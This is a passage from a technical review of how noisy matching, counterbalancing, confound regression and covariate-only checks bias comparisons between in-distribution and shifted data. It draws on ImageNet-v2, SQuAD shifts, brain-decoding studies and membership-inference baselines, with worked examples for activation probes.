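The matched set in the first row became known as ImageNet-v2. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original images, and chance could account for only about one point of that drop. Overfitting to the original images through years of tuning was also an unlikely cause, because the newest models should then have lost the most. Instead, the models kept almost the same ranking, and each extra point of accuracy on the original set went with 1.11 extra points on the new one.

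Recht and colleagues concluded that the models fail on slightly harder images. The table partly supports this, since accuracy clearly depends on selection frequency. But ImageNet-v2 had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original, so its images were no harder by this measure.

### How noisy readings spoil the match

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the small number of annotators. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible annotators who would accept it. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A Flickr candidate accepted by seven of ten annotators may well be a mediocre image that happened to get generous annotators, whereas an ImageNet image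 with the same score is more likely to be a good image that got strict ones.

Bayes' rule expresses this as

p(s | reading) ∝ p(s) × p(reading | s),

where s is the true selection frequency. The last factor is the same for both kinds of image, but p(s), which describes how common each true value is, differs between the two pools.

Engstrom and colleagues used beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1, to calculate the size of the error. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b). In their model, the candidates (the source) follow Beta(α, β) and the original images (the target) follow Beta(α + 1, β). The target's density is then proportional to s times the source's density, so a researcher who knew the true values of s could match perfectly by keeping each candidate with a probability proportional to s.

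In practice, the researcher has only k, the number of annotators out of n who accepted the candidate. Matching on readings means keeping a candidate with a probability proportional to the share of target images with that k divided by the share of source images with it. In the beta model, this ratio is proportional to k + α. Since k averages ns for an image with true value s, such an image stays in with a probability proportional to ns + α. The added α lets in too many poor images, and the result is a mixture:

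matched set = n / (n + α + β) × target + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × source.

With α = β = 2, the source has a mean of 0.500 and the target a mean of 0.600. With ten annotators, the matched set is 10/14, or 71 percent, target and 29 percent source, so its true mean is 0.71 × 0.600 + 0.29 × 0.500 ≈ 0.571.

| Annotators per image | Target share of the mixture | Average reading used for matching | Average true value |
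|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91% | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.600 | 0.596 |

The same error appears in individual pairs. When seven of ten annotators accept an image, its expected true value is 10/15 ≈ 0.667 if it comes from the target and 9/14 ≈ 0.643 if it comes from the source. An image's readings average out to its true value, but selecting images by their readings introduces bias. A larger pool of candidates doesn't help, because the formula depends on the number of readings per image, not the number of images.

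### Why the balance check failed

The third column of the table never changes, because the researcher chose the images to make those readings agree. A balance check that uses the same readings will therefore look perfect even if the match is poor.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. No analysis of those flips can distinguish the kept coins from the coins in pile A, but flipping a kept coin ten more times would almost certainly produce at least one tail and show that it came from pile B.

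For ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues collected new annotations by showing images from both test sets to 40 annotators each. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for ImageNet-v2, so the apparent two-point advantage of the new images became a 4.5-point deficit. Both frequencies are higher than the old ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their annotators and put more good images in each grid. These changes are unlikely to have favoured one set, because the annotators didn't know which set an image came from.

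The bias also appears in the original annotations. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per candidate and kept the other annotators' judgements for checking. The matched images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 among the annotators used for matching but 0.69 among the held-out annotators. In another test, they removed candidates that few held-out annotators had selected before matching the rest in the same way. Accuracy on the matched set rose by about 3 points, although its average selection frequency among the matching annotators stayed almost the same. If selection frequency had been measured without error, removing those candidates would have made no difference.

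They then estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Three methods gave different answers:

| Method | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting by the 40 new readings | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Modelling the noise | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

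Simple reweighting still corrects too little, because estimates from 40 readings are also noisy. The jackknife recalculates the result with one annotator left out at a time and uses the change to estimate the result with unlimited annotators. Engstrom and colleagues modeled the noise by fitting curves for the distribution of true selection frequencies and for the models' accuracy at each true frequency. They chose the curves that best reproduced the observed readings.

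The evidence that noisy matching caused a large part of the drop is strong, since even simple reweighting removes about half of it. The final figure of 3.6 points is less certain. Engstrom and colleagues' model treats all annotators as interchangeable, and they suspect that allowing for lenient and strict annotators would explain more of the drop. The original annotations support this explanation less clearly. Accuracy was 20.8 points lower on the unmatched Flickr candidates than on ImageNet. Reweighting the candidates using five of the original annotations per image reduced this gap to 14.0 points, and using ten reduced it to 12.2. If the gap keeps shrinking as the mixture formula implies, it levels off at about 9 points, whereas the same calculation with the new annotations gives about 4.7. This extrapolation assumes that accuracy rises linearly with selection frequency, which is doubtful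 for a pool with many mislabelled images. Engstrom and colleagues consider a final gap of about 4 points compatible with the old data, but say that ten annotators are too few to estimate it reliably.

Their work suggests three remedies: checking balance with fresh readings that weren't used in the matching, collecting more readings per item, or modeling the noise. Fresh readings reveal the error but don't remove it. Discarding the items that fail the fresh check would again select on noisy readings, so the researcher would need another set of readings to check the result.

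### Difficulty estimated from a few answers

A researcher comparing activations might estimate a problem's difficulty by sampling several answers from the model and counting the wrong ones. The mixture formula should apply here too, with failure rates in place of selection frequencies. This is an inference, because Engstrom and colleagues tested the mechanism only on human annotators. The formula fits model answers better in one respect, because repeated answers to the same prompt under the same settings are independent draws with a fixed probability of failure, while annotators differ from one another.

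Suppose the model's failure rates follow Beta(2, 2) on in-distribution problems, with a mean of 0.500, and Beta(3, 2) on shifted problems, with a mean of 0.600. The researcher samples five answers per problem and selects in-distribution problems to match the shifted ones on measured failure rate. The selected problems have a mean true failure rate of 0.556, so 44 percent of the original difference remains. A unit whose activation equals the true failure rate would show a gap of 0.044 between the matched sets, even though the shift does not change its activation at a given failure rate.

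Matching on whether the model got each problem right is the extreme case, because it uses a single answer per problem. Under the same assumptions, it leaves 80 percent of the difference. Reducing that to 10 percent takes 36 answers per problem, and reducing it to 5 percent takes 76. Fewer answers are enough if the model solves most problems either almost always or almost never. In one such case, α = β = 0.5, five answers per problem leave 17 percent of the difference.

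Sampling more answers usually takes little compute, and the researcher should keep some of them for the balance check. Alternatively, the researcher can match on each problem's expected failure rate given its set, instead of on the raw count. In the first example with ten answers, a shifted problem with six failures has an expected rate of 9/15 = 0.600. An in-distribution problem with six failures has an expected rate of 8/14 ≈ 0.571, and one with seven has 9/14 ≈ 0.643, so a suitable match lies between them. Matching this way balances the average failure rate if the assumed distributions are about right, but it doesn't balance the full distribution.

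Estimates based on many models have the same problem. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes a problem's latent difficulty from its estimate, which is the share of a reference group of language models that answer it wrongly. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, has a "hard" subset containing the 400 highest-ranked items from each of 13 tasks. Items rank higher if 14 models have a low average score on them and disagree more. Some of these items probably rank high because those 14 models happened to do badly on them, so other models of similar ability would score somewhat higher on the subset.

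*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) models the readings with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form,

P(model j solves problem i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − bᵢ))),

where θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the problem's difficulty. Fitting both together separates hard problems from weak models, which a plain average can't do when different models attempted different problems. The estimates of bᵢ still contain noise, though, so a match based on them needs a fresh check too.

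### How much difficulty explains

Better measurement helps only if the covariate captures what makes an item hard. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied a case in which several plausible covariates failed to capture difficulty. They used SQuAD, a test in which a model answers a question by picking out a span of text from a passage. They followed the original procedure to write new questions about passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, and matched passage lengths. Scores are F1 values, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answers from 0 to 100.

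Over 100 models scored about the same on the new Wikipedia questions as on the original ones, so the procedure itself had little effect. Average scores fell by 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. To test whether the mix of answers explained these drops, Miller and colleagues grouped the original questions by answer type, such as a person, a place or a number, and reweighted each model's scores on these types to match the new set's mix. Any drop larger than the reweighted scores predict must come from differences within the types.

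For Reddit, answer types predicted an average loss of 2 to 3 points, compared with the 14.0 observed. The grammatical difference between the question and the answer sentence predicted 1.9 points. The kind of reasoning required, which the researchers labelled by hand for 192 questions per set, predicted almost no loss. Miller and colleagues tested each covariate separately, so combinations might explain more, but the separate predictions add up to only about a third of the drop. The remainder could come from unfamiliar text or from kinds of difficulty that these categories miss. Labelling errors may also account for some of it, because a program assigned the answer types and may have made more mistakes on Reddit's informal language.

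Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, explained much more of a drop by using a measure derived from networks. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and gave each test image a confusion score:

confusion score = average over training of (−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j, averaged over the networks. The score is high when the networks are unsure or disagree. Calculating it doesn't require the correct label. Scores from a single pass through the training data fluctuated widely, so they averaged over all the passes, which reduces noise much as extra annotators do.

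The study compared CIFAR-10 with three shifted datasets. CIFAR-10.1 is a replication by Recht and colleagues, CIFAR-10.2 is a later replication by Lu, Nott and colleagues, and CINIC-10 is a noisier collection with the same classes. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs of one type of network.

| Test set | Mean confusion score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
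| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

Şimşek and colleagues divided the scores into 40 bins and measured accuracy in each bin on CIFAR-10. They then weighted these accuracies by the share of each shifted set's images in each bin to predict accuracy on that set. The predictions were good for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, which has the most labelling errors. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images with high scores.

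This success doesn't mean that the shifted images are harder for reasons unrelated to the shift. The confusion score comes from networks trained on the same data as the networks under study, so it measures how hard an image is for such networks and may itself reflect unfamiliarity.

A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration makes the ambiguity exact. A classifier with skill a recognises an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(a − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

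accuracy = Φ((a − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

With σ = 1, raising the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers accuracy from 84 to 74 percent for a classifier with skill 1.4 and from 50 to 36 percent for one with skill 0. The ranking stays the same and the weaker classifier loses more, as on ImageNet-v2. But the accuracies would be the same if the shift left difficulty unchanged and lowered every classifier's skill by 0.5, because a and μ enter the formula only as a − μ. We therefore can't tell from accuracies alone whether the images are harder or less familiar.

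### Comparisons with people

Human performance offers some independent evidence about difficulty. When members of Miller and colleagues' team answered the SQuAD questions, their scores fell by only 0.1 points on the *New York Times*, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. Greater difficulty for people therefore explains at most a small part of the models' losses. In Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the models.

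Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five trained people on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. On the 590 categories of objects, the people's accuracy was 4 percent higher than the best model's on the original images and 11 percent higher on ImageNet-v2. The best model's accuracy therefore fell more than theirs on the new images. This result is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' correction, because selection frequency reflects quick judgements by online annotators. An image that makes some annotators hesitate may still be easy for a trained person who takes more time.

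*GSM-Plus* (2024) altered problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems, for example by changing their numbers or wording. Human accuracy was 96.8 percent on a sample of the original problems and 98.8 percent on their variants, while GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.3 percent on the full original set to 85.6 percent on the full set of variants. A study that matched problems on human accuracy would have treated the two sets as about equally hard.

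Researchers also use people to check that a replicated test is as hard as the original, but a small check can miss a large difference. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems (standard deviation 0.93) and 4.36 GSM1k problems (1.11). The paper concludes that GSM1k is comparable in difficulty and perhaps slightly easier. These results were not used to choose the problems, so the check avoids the error that affected ImageNet-v2. But if the two sets of results are independent, a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 fewer GSM1k problems solved to 1.1 more (12 percent fewer to 27 percent more). The check also measures speed more than accuracy.

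*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) sets a stricter rule for replicating TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It accepts a replication only if none of four tests finds a difference from the original. A test can also miss a difference because the sample is small, so passing all four doesn't establish that the sets are equally hard. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference in difficulty in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that limit.

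## Tests of counterbalancing, regression and covariate-only checks

Matching on a noisy measure of difficulty leaves some confounding in place. Corrections can also go wrong when the covariate is measured without error, especially if the outcome is a probe's classification accuracy on held-out inputs. Several tests of this come from brain decoding.

### Dropping cases to balance the groups

Snoek and colleagues tested several corrections on brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. The classifier predicted a person's sex from the scan, with brain size as the confound. Brain size had a correlation of about 0.6 with sex, and a classifier that used only brain size scored about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. These numbers come from their 2018 preprint, and they drew the same conclusions in the version published in 2019.

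The study first tried counterbalancing, by dropping people until brain size no longer had a significant correlation with sex. This favours men with small brains and women with large ones. It removed 100 of the 217 people from the grey-matter data and 86 from the white-matter data. The classifier often did better afterwards, particularly on grey matter, even though it should have done worse with fewer people and no help from brain size.

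Snoek and colleagues concluded that counterbalancing had removed the people who were hard to classify. Classifiers trained on the remaining people were indeed less accurate on those removed. To illustrate the effect, they generated 1,000 artificial datasets and examined the one in which counterbalancing helped most, raising the score from 0.59 to 0.80. In that dataset, the classifier misclassified 75 percent of the removed cases and 20 percent of the others.

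This can happen even if nobody looks at the activations when choosing which inputs to drop. Suppose the shift raises a unit's activation by 2, and a long prompt lowers it by 2.

| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0 (80 inputs) | −2 (20 inputs) |
| Shifted | 2 (20 inputs) | 0 (80 inputs) |

A probe that reads this unit correctly classifies the 40 inputs with activations of 2 or −2 but is at chance on the 160 with an activation of 0, so its accuracy is 60 percent. Balancing length drops 120 inputs, all with an activation of 0, and leaves 20 in each cell. The probe is now at chance on only half of the inputs, so its accuracy rises to 75 percent.

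Snoek and colleagues call the increase a bias because the remaining cases no longer represent the population. That is fair if the claim is about the full sets. But in this example the shift raises the activation by 2 at any given length, and the mix of lengths in the full sets hides part of that effect, so the balanced figure is a better measure of what the shift does. Snoek and colleagues rejected this explanation for their own results because the classifier did so badly on the dropped cases, but that is what we would expect if the explanation were right. Their procedure chose cases using only the target and the confound, so cases that were merely hard would have produced errors about half the time. The error rate of 75 percent suggests that the confound was pushing the feature in the wrong direction.

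It is unclear whether the same thing happened in the brain scans. Either way, a researcher who balances two sets by dropping inputs should also test the probe on the dropped inputs. If accuracy differs greatly between the dropped and retained inputs, the result depends heavily on the mix of covariates, and the researcher should report that it applies only to the balanced population.

### Regression on the whole dataset

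Confound regression keeps every case. For each unit (or each point in a brain scan), the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the activation from the covariate, then subtracts the prediction:

corrected activation = activation − (a + b × covariate).

Snoek and colleagues first estimated a and b from all 217 people, as several earlier studies had done. They then measured accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the classifier on most of the data and tests it on the rest. Accuracy fell below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones. This is odd because a classifier that has lost its information should score near chance.

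The cause is easiest to see in the extreme case where the covariate is identical to the label. Regressing out the covariate then gives every unit a mean of exactly zero in each set. Suppose each set has ten inputs and the researcher holds out one from each. If the nine in-distribution training inputs average 0.1 on some unit, the held-out one must be at −0.9 to bring the total to zero. The probe learns that in-distribution inputs are slightly positive on this unit, so it classifies the strongly negative held-out input as shifted. A single unit causes this error only some of the time, but the effect accumulates over many units. In simulations with pure noise, 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target, accuracy was 0 percent.

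Weaker confounds and fewer features reduced the bias. In another simulation, which used only five features, whole-dataset regression appeared completely sound. Passing a test on a few units therefore wouldn't show that the method is sound for a probe that reads a layer with thousands of units.

The remedy is to estimate a and b from the training part of each fold and apply them to both parts, so that the held-out inputs do not influence the correction. With this change, accuracy on pure noise stayed at chance for every confound strength and number of features. On the brain scans, accuracy was lower than without correction but clearly above chance.

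More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, repeated the comparison with brain-activity scans from 377 people and checked the accuracy estimates against 54 others. Fold-wise regression gave estimates closer to the accuracy on the new people. The results were less clear for a third sample, which had a different scanner and a much wider range of ages. None of the four ways they tried of correcting the new scans was consistently best. A study of shifted inputs faces a similar problem if it estimates the regression on in-distribution activations and applies it to shifted ones, because a unit may respond to length differently under the shift.

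The bias may already have affected published conclusions. Snoek and colleagues discuss a 2013 study in which Todd and colleagues regressed out reaction time over the whole dataset and could no longer decode which rule a person was following. Woolgar and colleagues later corrected for reaction time in another way and could still decode the rule from many brain regions.

Adding a covariate such as prompt length to a probe's inputs doesn't remove the confound. In an ordinary regression, including the covariate lets the researcher read another variable's coefficient with the covariate held fixed. Probe studies usually report accuracy instead, and giving the probe prompt length as an extra input can only help it use length.

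### What nonlinear classifiers recover

Linear regression removes only linear relationships. If a unit is active on medium-length prompts and silent on short and long ones, the fitted slope is about zero and regression leaves the unit unchanged. A nonlinear probe can still use it to recognise medium-length prompts. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (Rane, de Man and colleagues, 2022) reports that two nonlinear classifiers could in some cases still detect sex and recruitment site from brain scans after these confounds had been regressed out.

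Regressing out a confound can also add information about it to features that had none. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed this in speech recordings from 126 people, some of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified the people with ADHD with an AUC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and depression score, with the regression fitted within each fold, raised the AUC to 0.86. Regressing out depression score alone raised it to 0.91.

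Shuffling every speech feature across people destroyed any connection with ADHD, but the AUC was still 0.84 after depression was regressed out again. The shuffled features contained nothing useful before the correction, so the regression itself must have supplied the information rather than clearing away noise to reveal a real signal. Depression scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis.

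Suppose a feature that can only be 0 or 1 averages 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other. Regression on group membership subtracts these averages, so the values become −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.52 and 0.48 in the second. Both groups now average zero, but a decision tree can easily tell them apart because they have no values in common. A similar problem can arise with continuous features that are skewed or have several peaks.

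Linear classifiers showed no such leakage in these tests, because each corrected feature has no linear relationship with the confound in the training data, so no weighted sum of the features has one either. On ten public datasets, Hamdan and colleagues used the target itself as the confound, the most extreme case possible. After correction, random forests and small neural networks each improved on seven of the ten datasets, while logistic regression got worse, as expected.

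They didn't test network activations, but the same arithmetic applies. Many units in a network output exactly zero for many inputs, and so do most features of a sparse autoencoder. If the regression predicts an activation of 0.001 × length, every zero becomes −0.001 × length, and the prompt length can be calculated from the corrected value. A nonlinear probe trained on the corrected activations could therefore detect length better than one trained on the originals.

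Any rise in accuracy after confound regression therefore needs an explanation. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports slightly better predictions of two cognitive test scores after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage. That is plausible, but the confound could also have been hiding part of the effect, as in the example with 60 and 75 percent. Repeating the analysis with shuffled features can help distinguish these explanations, but it can miss leakage. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the leakage showed up only when they shuffled within groups that had the same confound value.

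A more flexible regression would remove curved relationships, but Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, warn that it may also fit chance patterns and remove some of the signal of interest. It may be better to leave the activations alone and correct the evaluation. Hamdan and colleagues point to a method by Dinga and colleagues that works on the classifier's predictions. For a probe, the idea is to compute

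added value = R²(label from covariates and probe score) − R²(label from covariates alone),

where R² is the share of variance explained and the probe scores come from held-out inputs. The covariate model needs curved terms here too. Otherwise a probe that has learned the square of the length will seem to add something new.

Chyzhyk and colleagues propose choosing a test set in which the target and the confound are independent, and training on everything else. A classifier may still learn the confound in training, but this won't help it on the test set. But if the target and the confound are closely related, few balanced test sets exist, so every fold may test nearly the same inputs. Removing the balanced inputs from the training data also strengthens the confounding there, which may lead a probe to rely on the confound and make its test accuracy too low.

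### Regression for similarity scores

Regression can correct measurements other than a probe's accuracy. Cui and colleagues applied it to centered kernel alignment (CKA), the index on which two scrambled networks had scored as more similar than two related trained ones.

Let K be one network's table of similarities between its activations, and let K⁰ be the same kind of table for the inputs themselves, computed from their pixels. The correction fits a single coefficient and subtracts:

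corrected K = K − α × K⁰, with α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².

This α makes the squared entries of the corrected table as small as possible in total. Each network gets its own α, and Cui and colleagues then compute CKA from the two corrected tables. (They first remove the tables' negative eigenvalues, because CKA isn't defined for tables that have them.)

A simplified example with three pairs of images shows the effect. Network A has α = 1.04 and network B has α = 0.96.

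| Pair | Inputs | Network A | Network B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very alike | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Somewhat alike | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Unrelated | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The cosine similarity between the two networks' columns falls from 0.97 to −0.29 after the correction, so nearly all of the apparent agreement came from the images.

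Cui and colleagues demonstrated the correction on the first layer with 20 images. It reduced the score of the two scrambled networks from 0.99 to 0.43, but that of the related trained networks only from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained networks now score higher, as expected. A score of 0.43 is still high for networks full of random noise. A single linear coefficient may not capture everything the networks inherit from the pixels, and 20 images is a very small sample.

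A larger test compared a network trained on ImageNet with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers counted how many of the 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of networks with random noise added to their weights. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, none did with ordinary CKA, and all 50 did with corrected CKA. In the last four blocks, none did with either version. The test can't show whether that is a failure, because the deeper layers of networks trained on different tasks may have little in common.

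Cui and colleagues compared networks on one set of inputs at a time. Applying their argument to two input sets goes beyond the paper, but it matters for studies of distribution shift. Suppose a researcher compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and finds a similarity of 0.90 on in-distribution inputs and 0.50 on shifted ones. It would be natural to conclude that fine-tuning mainly changed how the model processes shifted inputs. But assume that each similarity table is just the input table plus a part specific to the network, and that the specific parts are unrelated. The correlation between the two tables is then

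V / (V + U),

where V is the variance of the input similarities and U is the variance of the network-specific part. If U = 1 in both sets, an in-distribution set with V = 9 gives 0.90 and a shifted set with V = 1 gives 0.50. The two versions of the model have nothing in common in either set except the inputs. The scores differ because the in-distribution set mixes near-duplicates with very different inputs, while the shifted inputs are all about equally similar.

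A researcher should therefore compute K⁰ and α separately for each set. It is also useful to score a pair of scrambled networks on both sets. If their scores differ between the sets as much as the trained networks' scores do, the inputs are enough to explain the difference. K⁰ is harder to choose for text, because a table of shared words won't remove similarity that comes from prompt length, and a table of prompt lengths won't remove similarity that comes from shared words. The correction also removes any agreement that follows the input similarities, even if training taught both networks to preserve them.

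### The Same Analysis Approach

Researchers can catch many of these failures by running their whole analysis on data whose right answer they know. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, make this a general rule and illustrate it with an experiment that looks balanced. People see conditions A and B once in each of four runs, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. In this example, the conditions have no effect, but the recording is always 10 on the first trial of a run and 20 on the second.

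| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. But in runs 2 to 4, A averages 16.7 and B 13.3, so a classifier trained on those runs learns that A is higher. In run 1, A is lower, and the classifier gets both trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0 percent. As with whole-dataset regression, because the conditions are exactly balanced overall, any difference between them in the training runs must be reversed in the held-out run.

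A researcher might look at reaction times next. If these also depend only on trial order, a t-test will find no difference between the conditions, and the researcher will wrongly rule out trial order as the cause. Running the same cross-validated classifier on the reaction times would again give 0 percent accuracy and expose the problem.

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the unchanged main analysis on design variables (such as trial order), additional measurements (such as reaction times) and simulated data with no effect. In a study of activations, the researcher would replace each activation vector with the prompt length and keep the same folds, weights, probe type and tuning. If the in-distribution and shifted prompts differ in length, this length-only probe might reach 80 percent accuracy. A probe that reaches 80 percent on the activations then proves very little, because it may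 have learned only length. After a successful correction for length, the length-only probe should score about 50 percent. A score far below that suggests that the correction conflicts with the folds. Replacing the activations with random vectors tests the rest of the procedure in the same way.

Rane and colleagues used the approach to choose a correction in their study of alcohol misuse in about 1,200 adolescents. Under each correction, they predicted misuse, sex and site from the scan, and misuse from sex alone and from site alone. Without any correction, all five predictions succeeded, so both confounds could have contributed to the main result.

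Dropping participants to balance the groups reduced the accuracy of predictions from sex and site to chance, but predictions from the scans also stopped being significant. Rane and colleagues attribute the loss of significance to removing 100 to 250 people from the training data. Copying participants from the smaller groups, in the training data only, also brought predictions from sex and site to chance without shrinking the sample. They adopted this method and reached final accuracies of 73 to 78 percent.

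The correction was chosen on one part of the data, and other participants were kept for the final test. This protects against picking a method that did well by luck, but not against confounds other than sex and site.

### Classifiers that never use the model

The clearest results from covariate-only checks come from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. A method that examines the model should do better at this than one that ignores it. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* compares the two kinds of method, and the table shows six of its eight test sets. Except in the last row, each figure is the percentage of training texts detected when the method wrongly flags 5 percent (for WikiMIA) or 1 percent (for the other test sets) of the texts that were not in the training data.

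| Test set | Best published method using the model | Classifier that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| Gutenberg | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| LAION-MI | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers and one later month | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, two adjacent months | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| BookMIA (AUC) | 0.880 | 0.914 |

WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which were probably in the training data, and pages about events from 2023 or later, which could not have been. A rule based only on the latest date mentioned in a text detected 52.3 percent of the earlier pages, more than the best published method. A classifier based on word counts detected nearly all of them. For full arXiv papers, the years in the citations were enough to separate earlier papers from later ones. Even papers from adjacent months differ. Those from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about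 25 times as likely as those from February to contain telltale terms such as "GPT-4".

The paper concludes that existing evaluations provide no evidence about whether models leak their training data. The support for this conclusion is strong for WikiMIA and Gutenberg but weaker for adjacent arXiv months, where the margin is 0.2 percentage points, and for BookMIA. Some authors in BookMIA appeared in both the training and test data of the word-count classifier. Without this overlap, the classifier's AUC was 0.803, below the published method's 0.880.

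A method could detect real traces of training and still score lower than a blind classifier, such as a rule based on dates, so a lower score doesn't prove that the method relies on the same cues. But its success on that test set isn't evidence that it detects those traces either. A researcher could test this by adding the method's score to the blind classifier and checking whether the combination does better than the blind classifier alone.

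A follow-up, *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025), extended the comparison to newer test sets and to images, where the classifiers used simple properties such as texture. The figures are AUCs.

| Test set | Best published method using the model | Classifier that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA-Text, 32 tokens | 0.962 | 0.849 |
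| VL-MIA-Text, 64 tokens | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (images) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr-2k (images) | 0.740 | 0.986 |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 0.840 | 0.999 |

The blind classifiers were almost perfect on these image sets, but they did worse than the published methods on three of the four text sets. On WikiMIA-hard, the published method does only slightly better, but the blind classifier is not far above chance, so the text differences it can detect probably don't explain the whole result. On VL-MIA-Text, the published method also does better, but differences between the texts could still explain most of its success.

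### Matched random words

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined a covariate-only check with two other checks. They studied when the vectors in a language model's output layer, one for each token in the vocabulary, become organised by meaning. To do this, they trained probes to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. In the Pythia models, the categories became decodable between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through pretraining.

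Words in one category may also resemble each other in frequency or length, and a probe could use those properties. He and colleagues therefore ran three controls. In the first, a probe received only such properties of the token, not its vector. In the second, a probe had to recognise random sets of tokens matched to the real categories. In the third, they shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar properties.

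Matched random sets can reveal more than a probe on the covariates alone. In an invented example, one probe recognises animal nouns with 85 percent accuracy, and a second recognises random words of the same frequency and length with 70 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. The random words share no meaning, so the second probe's 20 points above chance must come from the matched properties, and only the first probe's additional 15 points can count as evidence of meaning. The second probe uses the same vectors in the same way as the first, so it picks up frequency in whatever form the vectors contain it. A probe that receives frequency as a single number may miss some of this information.

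The same idea would work for two sets of inputs. The researcher would draw two groups from a pool of in-distribution inputs, one matching the lengths in the in-distribution set and the other matching the lengths in the shifted set. Neither group is shifted, so any success in telling them apart comes from length or from properties that vary with it. This requires enough in-distribution inputs at every length found in the shifted set.

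He and colleagues used other baselines for their probes on hidden states: a probe trained on the model before any pretraining, one on the prompt's tokens alone and one on random numbers. The untrained model is a useful baseline for claims about unfamiliarity, as it was for the image detectors. If a probe on the untrained model separates in-distribution from shifted inputs as well as a probe on the trained model does, the separation comes from differences in the inputs rather than from training.

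### Covariates left out of the check

These checks can detect differences only in the covariates they include. For example, the creators of LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, filtered it to make the training examples hard to tell apart from the others. Emelyanov and colleagues tested it with a classifier that used properties of the images. The classifier detected 1.1 percent of the training examples at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, which is about what guessing would achieve, and they describe the set as mostly unaffected by distribution shift. But *Blind Baselines* had detected 8.9 percent at the same false alarm rate by looking for rare words in the captions.

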